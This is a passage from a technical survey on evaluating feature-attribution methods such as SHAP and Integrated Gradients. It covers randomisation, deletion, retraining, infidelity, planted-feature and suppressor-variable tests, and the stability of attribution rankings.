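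The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves part of the network intact. The model is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whether $g$ is trained or random. A faithful method should give that pixel zero attribution in both cases. Shapley values do this by definition, since a feature that never adds anything gets zero. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a standard image network and found that uniform areas, such as the surface of a lake, stayed irrelevant. A good method should therefore produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomisation.

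Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with blurred patches and records how the output changes. Guided Backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but substantially outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test. Researchers who used only one test could discard a method that does well in the other.

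*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. It avoids the problem with SSIM because it doesn't compare maps, but it assumes that training makes explanations simpler. That may be reasonable for photographs, but it is awkward for a study of concentration, where the aim would be to find out whether training has that effect.

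### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it, which should not affect the attributions. In a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, adding $m$ to the input and subtracting $w^\top m$ from $b$ leaves every prediction the same, and the gradient is still $w$. But a method that multiplies each weight by its input now gives $w_i(x_i + m_i)$ instead of $w_i x_i$.

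For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the result depends on the reference point. Suppose a model multiplies body temperature by 0.1, and a hospital switches from Celsius to Kelvin, so 38 °C becomes about 311 K. With a fixed baseline of zero, the temperature's attribution rises from 3.8 to 31.1, which could easily make it dominate the profile. If the baseline is instead an average patient at 37 °C, and the hospital converts that value too, the attribution is 0.1 on both scales. SHAP with background data therefore passes the test if the background data shifts with the inputs.

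### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion tests change the input and watch the prediction. A researcher ranks the features by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked feature with a neutral value, then the next, and so on, and plots the model's output at each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, summarised the curve by the average drop,

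$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of steps. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. Insertion tests run the other way. They start from a neutral input and restore the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used both curves in *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers.

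Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. Its network classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent after a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on images with the same proportion of pixels missing reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

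Tabular data has the same problem. Marginal SHAP already computes its attributions by running the model on impossible patients, whose combinations of feature values can't occur. If a deletion test replaces deleted values with values from the same background data, every point on its curve is a value of $v(S)$, the function from which SHAP computed the attributions. The test can therefore check the calculation, but not whether the model's behaviour on impossible patients should affect the attributions.

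The choice of neutral value also favours some methods over others. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues was a deletion test that used averages as neutral values, which favoured marginal attributions. A method with a different baseline could do worse on this test even if it were just as faithful to the model.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They compute attributions for every training and test image and replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for several fractions of pixels, with five training runs for each. A ranking is considered better if the new networks are less accurate.

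The first test of removing features and retraining the model used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. The test used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top, and removed the top-ranked features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which would make this ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and the test began removing useful ones.

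Three common methods did worse on photographs than a random ranking. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. It includes a second test by Hooker and colleagues that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest.

| Ranking | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Gradient | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.4 | 68.2 |
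| Guided Backpropagation | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 63.3 | 11.1 |

Removing the top 90 percent of pixels leaves the bottom 10 percent. For Integrated Gradients, both the top tenth and the bottom tenth are therefore more useful than a random tenth. The ranking kept the signs of the attributions, so the bottom tenth contains the pixels with the most negative attributions rather than the least important pixels. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking them, the three methods did slightly better than random.

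SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better in the removal test. Yet the tenth of pixels it ranked highest was no more useful than a random tenth, probably because it selects whole objects. Removing an object destroys most of the information about it, but when only a tenth of the pixels are kept, they may preserve more of the scene if they are scattered than if they are clustered in one place.

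SHAP gave similar results to the three common methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10's small photographs and included DeepSHAP, another version of SHAP for neural networks. With DeepSHAP, as with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed.

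Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random result on three image datasets and explain much of it by the signs of the attributions. They show that a feature can have a negative attribution for one class and still carry information about it, because the feature is even stronger evidence for another class. When features are ranked by signed value, ROAR leaves such features in place and the retrained network learns to use them. Ranking by absolute value avoids this. Attribution profiles use absolute values, so the failures of signed rankings are weak evidence against these profiles.

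### What retraining measures

A more basic objection is that ROAR evaluates a retrained model, not the one the attributions describe. In the earlier example of a model that computes $2x_1$ and ignores an exact copy, $x_2$, marginal SHAP correctly gives all the attribution to $x_1$. If a researcher removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model can use $x_2$ instead and lose no accuracy, so the attribution looks wrong. Deletion without retraining gets this case right, because the original model's output falls from 2 to 0 when $x_1$ goes from 1 to 0.

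Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until every copy of the same information is removed, so they recommend testing many removal levels. They also warn against using ROAR in its basic form for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision tree with a single split. This matters for SHAP on tabular data, where lasso models and boosted trees often ignore some columns. They suggest either masking the ignored inputs before retraining or recomputing the attributions after each round.

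Conversely, a ranking can score well without describing the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two independent yes-or-no features, the first of which is identical to the label. An explanation that identifies whichever feature the model uses will sometimes select the second, and removing that feature does not make a retrained model less accurate. An explanation that always selects the first feature, regardless of the model, gets a better score. Shih and colleagues describe ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset.

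For this reason, Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the training data. The rest of the network is unchanged, so the test stays closer to the original model. It is also about a hundred times faster than keeping the features and retraining the whole network. In this test, Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on all three of the study's smaller datasets.

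However, Cai and colleagues present this result as a success for the test partly because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to do best. That argument is circular if the aim is to find out whether Integrated Gradients is faithful. When they applied the test to a Swin transformer, a newer type of image network, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from a random ranking.

They suggest cancellation as one possible cause. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because each feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. Resetting either feature alone to its baseline value would change the output from 0 to 1, so the model relies on both. But there is no profile to measure, because the absolute values of the attributions sum to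 zero.

### Clues in the mask

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from which features are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of missing pixels are an additional cue. Similarly, in a mortality model, removing the features that raise each patient's predicted risk the most will tend to delete age from the records of old patients and leave it in those of young ones. A retrained model could then learn that a missing age means an old patient.

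Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, responded to this leak with ROAD (RemOve And Debias). It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, so the gaps are harder to detect. It also does not require retraining the model.

The mask's shape can still affect scores under ROAD. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before using them to rank pixels. A Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, although blurring cannot add information about the model and so should not make an explanation more faithful. Blurred maps cause pixels to be removed in blocks, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 62 percent when a random 90 percent of the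 pixels were removed, but only 5 percent when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

Part of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared may come from this effect, since its masks also cover whole objects. Tabular data has no equivalent of a blur, because column order is arbitrary, so rankings of attribution methods on photographs are a poor guide to their rankings on patient records. Correlated columns could produce a similar effect, though, because removing a whole group of them destroys more information than removing the same number of unrelated columns.

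### Tests that use only the order

Deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD use attributions only to rank the features, so any two profiles with the same ranking get the same score, whatever the sizes of the attributions. This limitation is especially serious for claims about concentration, which depend on those sizes.

If a model adds up four inputs, the correct attributions for an input of (4, 3, 2, 1) with a baseline of zero are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A faulty method might report 8.5, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, which also sum to the output of 10. The effective number of features is 3.6 for the correct profile and 1.7 for the faulty one. Both profiles rank the features in the same order, so deletion takes the output from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0 for each, an average drop of 6 when the starting point is counted as a drop of zero. A good deletion score is therefore evidence that the ranking is right, but not that the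 profile is concentrated.

The same applies to Spearman's rank correlation in the randomisation tests. Two maps can have exactly the same rank order and still differ in how concentrated they are.

Infidelity is a measure that does use the sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, alongside a measure of how much an explanation changes under small changes to the input. Infidelity is the expected squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs:

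$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input and $\Phi$ contains the attributions per unit of each feature. SHAP values already include each feature's distance from the baseline, so if the change resets a set of features $R$ to the baseline, the prediction from the attributions is the sum of the SHAP values of the features in $R$.

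In the example with four inputs, suppose $R$ is a single feature chosen at random. The correct profile predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The faulty profile is wrong by 4.5, 2, 1.6 and 0.9, which gives an average squared error of about 6.9. Infidelity therefore detects the false concentration that deletion misses.

The infidelity score depends on which changes the researcher tries. If the researcher only reset all four features at once, both profiles would correctly predict the drop of 10 and score 0. Interactions between features can also give exact Shapley values a bad score. In the first section's example of a patient with a 60 percent predicted risk of death, the Shapley values were 30 points for age and 20 for blood pressure. Treating only her age as unknown lowers the prediction by 40 points, and treating only her blood pressure as unknown lowers it by 30. The Shapley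 values are off by 10 points each time, which gives an infidelity of 100. Attributions of 40 and 30 would score a perfect 0, even though they sum to 70 and her risk is only 50 points above the average.

A researcher could also choose the changes so that SHAP is guaranteed to score best. KernelSHAP's regression minimises a weighted squared error, and infidelity equals this error if the changes are weighted the same way. Shapley values then have the lowest possible infidelity among attributions that sum to the correct total. Such a comparison would give little evidence about which method is more faithful.

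Infidelity is more informative for comparing attribution profiles that share the same order and total. A researcher who reports a concentrated profile can make flatter and steeper versions of it and compute the infidelity of each, using input changes similar to those that matter in practice. If several versions fit almost equally well, the test gives little reason to believe the reported degree of concentration.

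## Testing attribution methods against known answers

Researchers can check attributions directly if they decide in advance what a model or dataset contains. The most common way is to plant a feature, such as a watermark, in otherwise natural data and see how much attribution it receives.

### Planted features

Adding a feature to a dataset does not force a model to use it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared attributions between models that were supposed to differ in how much they relied on a feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained to recognise backgrounds could ignore a planted foreground object, even one that always appeared with the same label. Low attribution to the object would then be correct.

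Zhou and colleagues make the planted feature necessary by making the rest of the image useless for predicting the label. In a two-class task, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original image predicts them. They then alter only the images whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark. A network that scores well above 50 percent on unseen images must be using the alteration.

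Their measure is the planted region's share of the total absolute attribution,

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|},$$

where $R$ contains every pixel that the alteration could have changed. It includes those pixels even in unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence about the label.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image networks, each on photographs of two similar bird species with one of five alterations: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random noise, or a watermark. Knowledge of birds would not help predict the labels, but 70 of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy.

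Zhou and colleagues reasoned that the planted region should receive nearly all the attribution in these 70 networks. None of the five methods they tested did this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40 percent of the image, it received an average of 69 percent of SHAP's attribution, compared with the 40 percent expected from a random map. A pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it.

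The results also depended on the type of alteration planted. All the methods had trouble with some alterations, and they often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The share of SHAP attribution on the watermark rose fairly steadily as training went on and accuracy rose, but the trend was weak or noisy for other alterations. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more attribution than smaller ones, even though the networks relied on both. This is unfortunate because people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

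Attention weights, which a language network uses to combine information from different words, did much worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The network exceeded 97 percent accuracy, so it must have been using the articles, since the labels were unrelated to the rest of the text. Yet the articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

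However, an attribution can be correct even if it gives the planted feature less than 100 percent of the total. Suppose a watermark moves a model's score up or down by 4 points, and each of 60 other pixels moves it up or down by 0.05. The other pixels can move the score by at most 3 points in total, so the watermark always decides the class and accuracy is perfect. With a baseline of zero, the exact attributions give the watermark only 4/7, or 57 percent, of the total absolute attribution. High accuracy shows that the planted feature determines the class, but SHAP divides up the score, which other features can change without changing the class.

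### The same watermark without the information

In this design, every accurate network uses the planted feature, so a method that highlighted any watermark at all would do well. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added the missing control. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions:

- The watermark appeared on 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats, so it helped to predict the class.
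- The watermark appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class.
- No training image had a watermark.

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored 0.89 on both sets.

Clark and colleagues then explained every network's predictions on the same test images, with and without a watermark. For each image, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class during training accounted for at most 3 percent. The five methods included Gradient SHAP, the version of SHAP that Zhou and colleagues had used.

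The attributions to the watermark may have been correct. Even networks trained without watermarks responded to them, and their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. A network trained on the second set might also have learned to subtract the watermark from the picture underneath. But a highlighted watermark is weak evidence that a network has learned to associate it with a class, which makes SHAP's relatively good watermark results in the earlier study less impressive.

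### Suppressor variables

Subtracting interference can make a feature useful to a model even if the feature is unrelated to the target. Suppose one sensor records a heart signal plus interference from the patient's movement, and a second sensor records only the movement:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The target is the signal $z$, which is either 1 or −1. The noise $\eta$ has mean zero and is independent of $z$. A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than chance, but $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the target exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

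Both features average zero, so the marginal SHAP values for this linear model are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. When $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, these values are 4 and −3, and the suppressor gets 43 percent of the absolute total. With the same $z$, its share is 60 percent when $\eta = -3$, where the values are −2 and 3, and 8 percent when $\eta = 0.1$. The concentration of the profile therefore depends on the noise the model cancels, although the model and its accuracy are the same in every case.

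The conditional rule reduces the suppressor's attribution but does not remove it. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and again $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$. The expected output is $\tanh(1)$, or 0.76, if we know only that $x_1 = 4$. It is 0 if we know only $x_2$, and 1 if we know both. The attributions are then 0.88 for $x_1$ and 0.12 for $x_2$.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive such results for a more general model, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier is proportional to

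$$x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2,$$

so marginal SHAP gives the suppressor some attribution unless the correlation is zero. Integrated Gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction, do the same. So do tests that remove or shuffle a feature, since the classifier gets worse without $x_2$. A deletion test would therefore support SHAP's answer.

Wilming and colleagues consider this answer wrong, because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Four of the methods they analysed give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. The simplest computes the covariance of each feature with the model's output, which in the sensor example is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

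They also warn that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. However, weights depend on the units of measurement, and SHAP values do not. In their two-feature model, the suppressor's mean absolute marginal SHAP value is never higher than that of $x_1$, although it can be higher for individual predictions. With more features, a suppressor could rank above features that carry weak information about the target.

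### Right about the model or right about the world

SHAP can be defended against this objection, at least with the marginal rule, because it is meant only to describe the model. Chen and colleagues call such attributions "true to the model", and in the sensor example they are. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 when $\eta = 3$, the model's output jumps from 1 to 4. If someone moves that sensor so that it picks up twice as much movement, the output becomes −2 and the model predicts the wrong class. An assessment of the model's robustness therefore needs to account for its reliance on $x_2$.

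This reply is convincing, but it rules out many of the ways people use SHAP. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor may alter a model's prediction without altering the real outcome, so telling someone to change it is poor advice if they want a different outcome. Experts may also distrust a good model because it relies on a feature they know is unrelated to the disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the problem to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once their common effect is known. Here, the heart signal and the movement both affect $x_1$, so knowing $x_1$ makes the movement informative about the heart.

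The opposite case is a feature that predicts the target but that the model ignores, such as the unused copy in the earlier example of $f(x) = 2x_1$. Comparing the two cases shows what each method measures.

| | Suppressor | Unused copy of a predictive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | Yes | No |
| Is it associated with the target? | No | Yes |
| Marginal SHAP | Nonzero | Zero |
| Conditional SHAP | Nonzero | Nonzero |
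| Covariance with the output | Zero | Nonzero |

In both cases, marginal SHAP is a reliable way to learn about the model, and covariance is a reliable way to learn about the target. Conditional SHAP is unreliable for either purpose. The Ethiopian study of newborn deaths took the relationships in its SHAP plots as a sign of "epidemiological validity", but the plots don't support that claim because it requires evidence about the world and the attributions describe a model.

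Another option is to change the model instead of the attribution method. In their search for causal genes, Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty encourages it to spread weight among correlated genes. Marginal attributions were then spread among those genes because the model's weights were.

Nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in practice. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues found that SHAP and many other methods failed to reject suppressors in a simulation, but they note that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary between fields. They also acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the target. When a suppressor is partly related to the target, it is unclear how much importance it should get.

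### SHAP inside a language model

The gap between a model and what it represents also matters in research on language models. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to the features of a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts each list into a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and approximately reconstructs the original list from them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

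Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The probes used 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from GPT-2 Small, an old language model. One probe, a logistic regression, was right 76 percent of the time, and the other, a small neural network, 74 percent. The researchers then used SHAP to divide each probe's output among the features.

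They then changed features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If SHAP's scores carry over to the language model, features with large scores should have large effects, and each effect should have the same sign as the feature's score.

Across 116 features that were active often enough to test, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of the effect of changing it was 0.26 for the logistic probe and 0.28 for the neural probe. Both correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlations for direction were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was distinguishable from zero. These figures come from changing the features only at the last token, where the SHAP scores were computed. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed them at every token, the neural probe's correlation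 for size fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant after correction.

They also ran the test on random draws of just 20 features. In the first draw, the correlations for size were −0.08 and −0.30. Over ten draws with different random seeds, the correlations averaged 0.26 and 0.19. After correction across all ten seeds, none of the 80 tests for the logistic probe or the 70 for the neural probe was significant.

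This does not rule out an association. With 20 features, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5 percent level even before correction, so these tests would usually miss a true correlation of 0.25. The draws also overlap because they all come from the same 116 features, so they are not ten independent replications. The full set of 116 features gives the better estimate, which is a weak association with the size of the effects and no clear association with their direction.

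Agreement between attribution methods was poor evidence of their accuracy. For the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. For the logistic probe, the three methods agreed perfectly because they reduce to the same formula.

The weak correlations also do not mean that SHAP was wrong about the probes. For the logistic probe, the SHAP values were exact. But Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured the effects in GPT-2, which could use the features differently from a probe trained on top of it. For example, a probe might use one feature to cancel noise in another, while GPT-2 ignores the first. The study is better evidence against treating a probe's attributions as facts about the language model than against SHAP as a description of the probe.

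In a further test that came closer to having a known answer, Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 pairs of sentences. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" or deleted the only emotional word, then checked whether SHAP ranked the features that had changed above the others. The AUC was 0.79 for additions but 0.52, about chance, for deletions. This resembles the finding that saliency maps detect a watermark's presence better than its absence. The additions were also an easier test, because the new clause came at the end of the sentence, where SHAP was explaining the probe.

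### From synthetic data to a real model

A failure on planted data is usually more informative than a pass. If a method misses a feature that decides every label, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. A pass is mainly evidence that the method works for features similar to the planted one, and SHAP's results changed even between a watermark and a colour shift. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests methods in a fully synthetic environment. It acknowledges that its settings "may appear primitive compared to real-world datasets" and presents them as a controlled test to run before deployment.

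A test on tabular data can easily be too simple. If a researcher adds a column that copies the label, a decision tree can split on that column once and ignore everything else. Exact marginal SHAP then gives the column all the attribution by definition. Real measurements overlap, interact and contain noise, and a useful test needs to include some of these complications.

One compromise is to keep real inputs and simulate only the outcome, as Chen and colleagues did in their gene study. This preserves the correlations among the genes, but the simulated outcome is a sum of 40 genes plus noise, which is probably much simpler than the real biology. *Scrutinizing XAI* likewise recommends that researchers routinely run simulations with realistic data from their own field.

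### A combined protocol

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they say is not an agreed standard. Three items define the question: the model and the output to explain, the features and how they are grouped, and the baseline or background data. Four cover the method: the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the approximation error, including random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: a randomisation check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

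A study can complete the checklist and still leave readers with little idea of how good its attributions are. In an illustrative report on a credit model, Sarpong and Commey give an infidelity of 0.012 for a predicted probability of default. Infidelity is a squared error, so this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 percentage points, which could be large if most applicants have a low risk of default.

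The checklist also doesn't require a test with a known answer. The survey does describe one for text classifiers, in which researchers plant known shortcut words, confirm that the model uses them and check that they rank near the top. It notes that the planted task has to match the problem the researchers are looking for. A fuller protocol could add such a test to the checklist:

1. Report the seven items that define the question and the method, and run the shuffled-label control.
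2. Plant a feature that resembles the suspected problem in size, visibility and correlation with other features. Train several models in which it predicts the label and several in which it is equally common but uninformative. Change the feature directly to see how much each model responds, and check that the attributions differ accordingly.
3. If the claim is about concentration, write formulas that use, say, 2, 10 and 50 of the real columns with known weights. Explain these formulas with the same software and settings, and check that the effective number of features comes out right. A test that only measures the planted feature's share would not reveal how the method distributes the rest.
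4. Change features in the real model, singly and in groups, and compare the sizes of the effects with the attributions. Measure the effects on the same model and output that SHAP explains, use enough features to detect a moderate correlation, and correct for the number of tests. If the altered inputs are too unrealistic, the test by Cai and colleagues that keeps the top features and retrains only the final layer is an alternative for neural networks.
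5. Check whether each highly ranked feature is associated with the outcome by itself. If it is not, it may be a suppressor or matter only in combination with other features, and its attribution should not be read as a finding about the outcome.

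## Whether the same attributions come back

Researchers often cite stable attributions as a reason to trust a model. How much this is worth depends on what changed between one analysis and the next. There are five main possibilities:

| What changes | What stays the same | What unstable attributions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the estimator | Model and input | The explainer used too few samples |
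| The input, slightly | Model and method | The model behaves differently nearby, or the method exaggerates small differences |
| The training data or random seed | Training procedure | The data do not determine which features a model will use |
| The choice among equally accurate models | Data and accuracy | Several ways of using the features predict equally well |
| The attribution method | Model and input | The methods measure different things, or one is inaccurate |

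### Near ties

Rankings can be unstable even when the scores hardly move. Suppose two features have mean scores of 0.30 and 0.29, and each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score. The difference between the scores then has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.028. The probability that the second feature comes out ahead is

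$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.028}\right) \approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The order therefore reverses in about 36 percent of runs, and two runs disagree about the leading feature 46 percent of the time.

With the same errors, a gap of 0.05 between the scores reverses in only 4 percent of runs, and a gap of 0.10 almost never does. Averaging runs also helps, but it takes 25 runs to bring the original 36 percent down to 4. Correlated errors change these figures. Reversals become rarer if a background sample raises both scores together, and more common if two overlapping features split the same credit, so that one score rises as the other falls.

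When two nearly tied features swap ranks, the profile's concentration barely changes, because concentration indices ignore which feature has which share. But concentration does affect how stable the ranking is. A concentrated profile tends to have a stable leading feature because its share is well above the next one, while a perfectly even profile has no gaps, so noise alone determines its ranking. A finding that concentrated profiles have more stable rankings may therefore reflect only these differences in gap size.

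Measures of top-$k$ overlap can make near ties look like large changes. If the third and fourth features swap places, the old and new top-three lists share two of four features. Their Jaccard distance (one minus the shared fraction) is 0.5, whether the scores differed by 0.001 or by 0.1. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, a paper from the 2024 AAAI conference, raises a related objection for images. If the highest attributions move to neighbouring pixels, top-$k$ overlap can fall sharply even though the map still highlights the same object, so even random noise can look like a strong attack on the explanation. Columns in a table have no neighbours, but a researcher can make a similar allowance by reporting the gap between two features' scores alongside any change in their order.

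### Repeating the estimate

Kelodjou and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, traced KernelSHAP's instability to its random choice of feature subsets. Their variant selects the subsets in layers by size, so every run gives the same attributions. They also proposed a method that uses only the first layer and needs less computation.

Removing the randomness doesn't remove the error, though. Suppose a model has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only if the first and at least one other are "yes". For an input of four "yes" values and a baseline of four "no" values, the exact Shapley values are 0.75 for the first feature and 0.083 for each of the others. If KernelSHAP's regression uses only the subsets with exactly one feature known or exactly one unknown, it gives 0.625 and 0.125 instead. Every run would return these same values, which spread the attribution more evenly across the features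 than the exact values do.

The background data are another source of randomness. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model on four tabular datasets. They explained the same predictions five times, using a different random seed and 100 background examples each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. With ordinary random sampling, the least stable case was an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, trained on 36,000 borrowers to predict serious late payment. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs. Choosing the 100 examples by compressing the training data into a representative subset reduced this to 32.0 percent.

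The attributions changed in this case because a different group of 100 borrowers supplied the unknown values, which changed the value function. A stable choice of subsets would not have helped, because the borrower data have 10 features and KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 evaluations covered every possible subset. Using more background examples should make the attributions more stable, but it requires more computation.

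Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two smaller datasets, with fewer than 1,000 examples each, retraining usually changed the attributions more than resampling the background did. Resampling the background changed them more on the two larger datasets. A researcher with a small dataset may therefore gain little from a better estimator if retraining would change the model itself.

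They conclude that measures of magnitude can hide this instability. For the borrower data, the Euclidean distance between two runs' attributions exceeded a reference threshold in about 0 percent of comparisons, while the FT-Transformer's top three features changed enough to exceed a separate threshold in 49 percent. This contrast is partly a result of how they set the thresholds, which are not equally strict. The distance threshold comes from dividing a total attribution of 0.4 at random, twice and independently, and is about 0.125 for 10 features under their formula. The rank threshold comes from two noisy copies of the same ranking, and replacing one of the top three features is enough to exceed it. The 42.9 percent figure for the leading feature does not depend on a threshold, so it is better evidence.

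On the borrower data, attributions for confident predictions (above 90 percent or below 10 percent) were sometimes less stable than those for predictions near 50 percent. Hwang and colleagues suggest that attributions for confident predictions are small and close together, so small errors can reorder them.

### Small changes to the input

A small change to the input can also change the attributions while leaving the prediction the same, as Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) showed for image classifiers. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among the evidence that small input changes can substantially alter attribution rankings.

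Attributions can change sharply between nearly identical inputs even when they are calculated correctly. In the first section's example, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, Integrated Gradients assigned the whole output to whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was smaller. It therefore gives everything to $x_1$ at (1, 1.01) and to $x_2$ at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 at both points. The Shapley values are one half each at both points.

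The function switches from depending on $x_1$ to depending on $x_2$, and someone who wants to know which input currently limits the output would want the attributions to switch too. The switch therefore doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is broken. Unstable attributions can accurately describe a model whose behaviour changes over a short distance. To check whether they do, a researcher can change the features directly at each of the two inputs and compare the model's responses.

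### New data and new training runs

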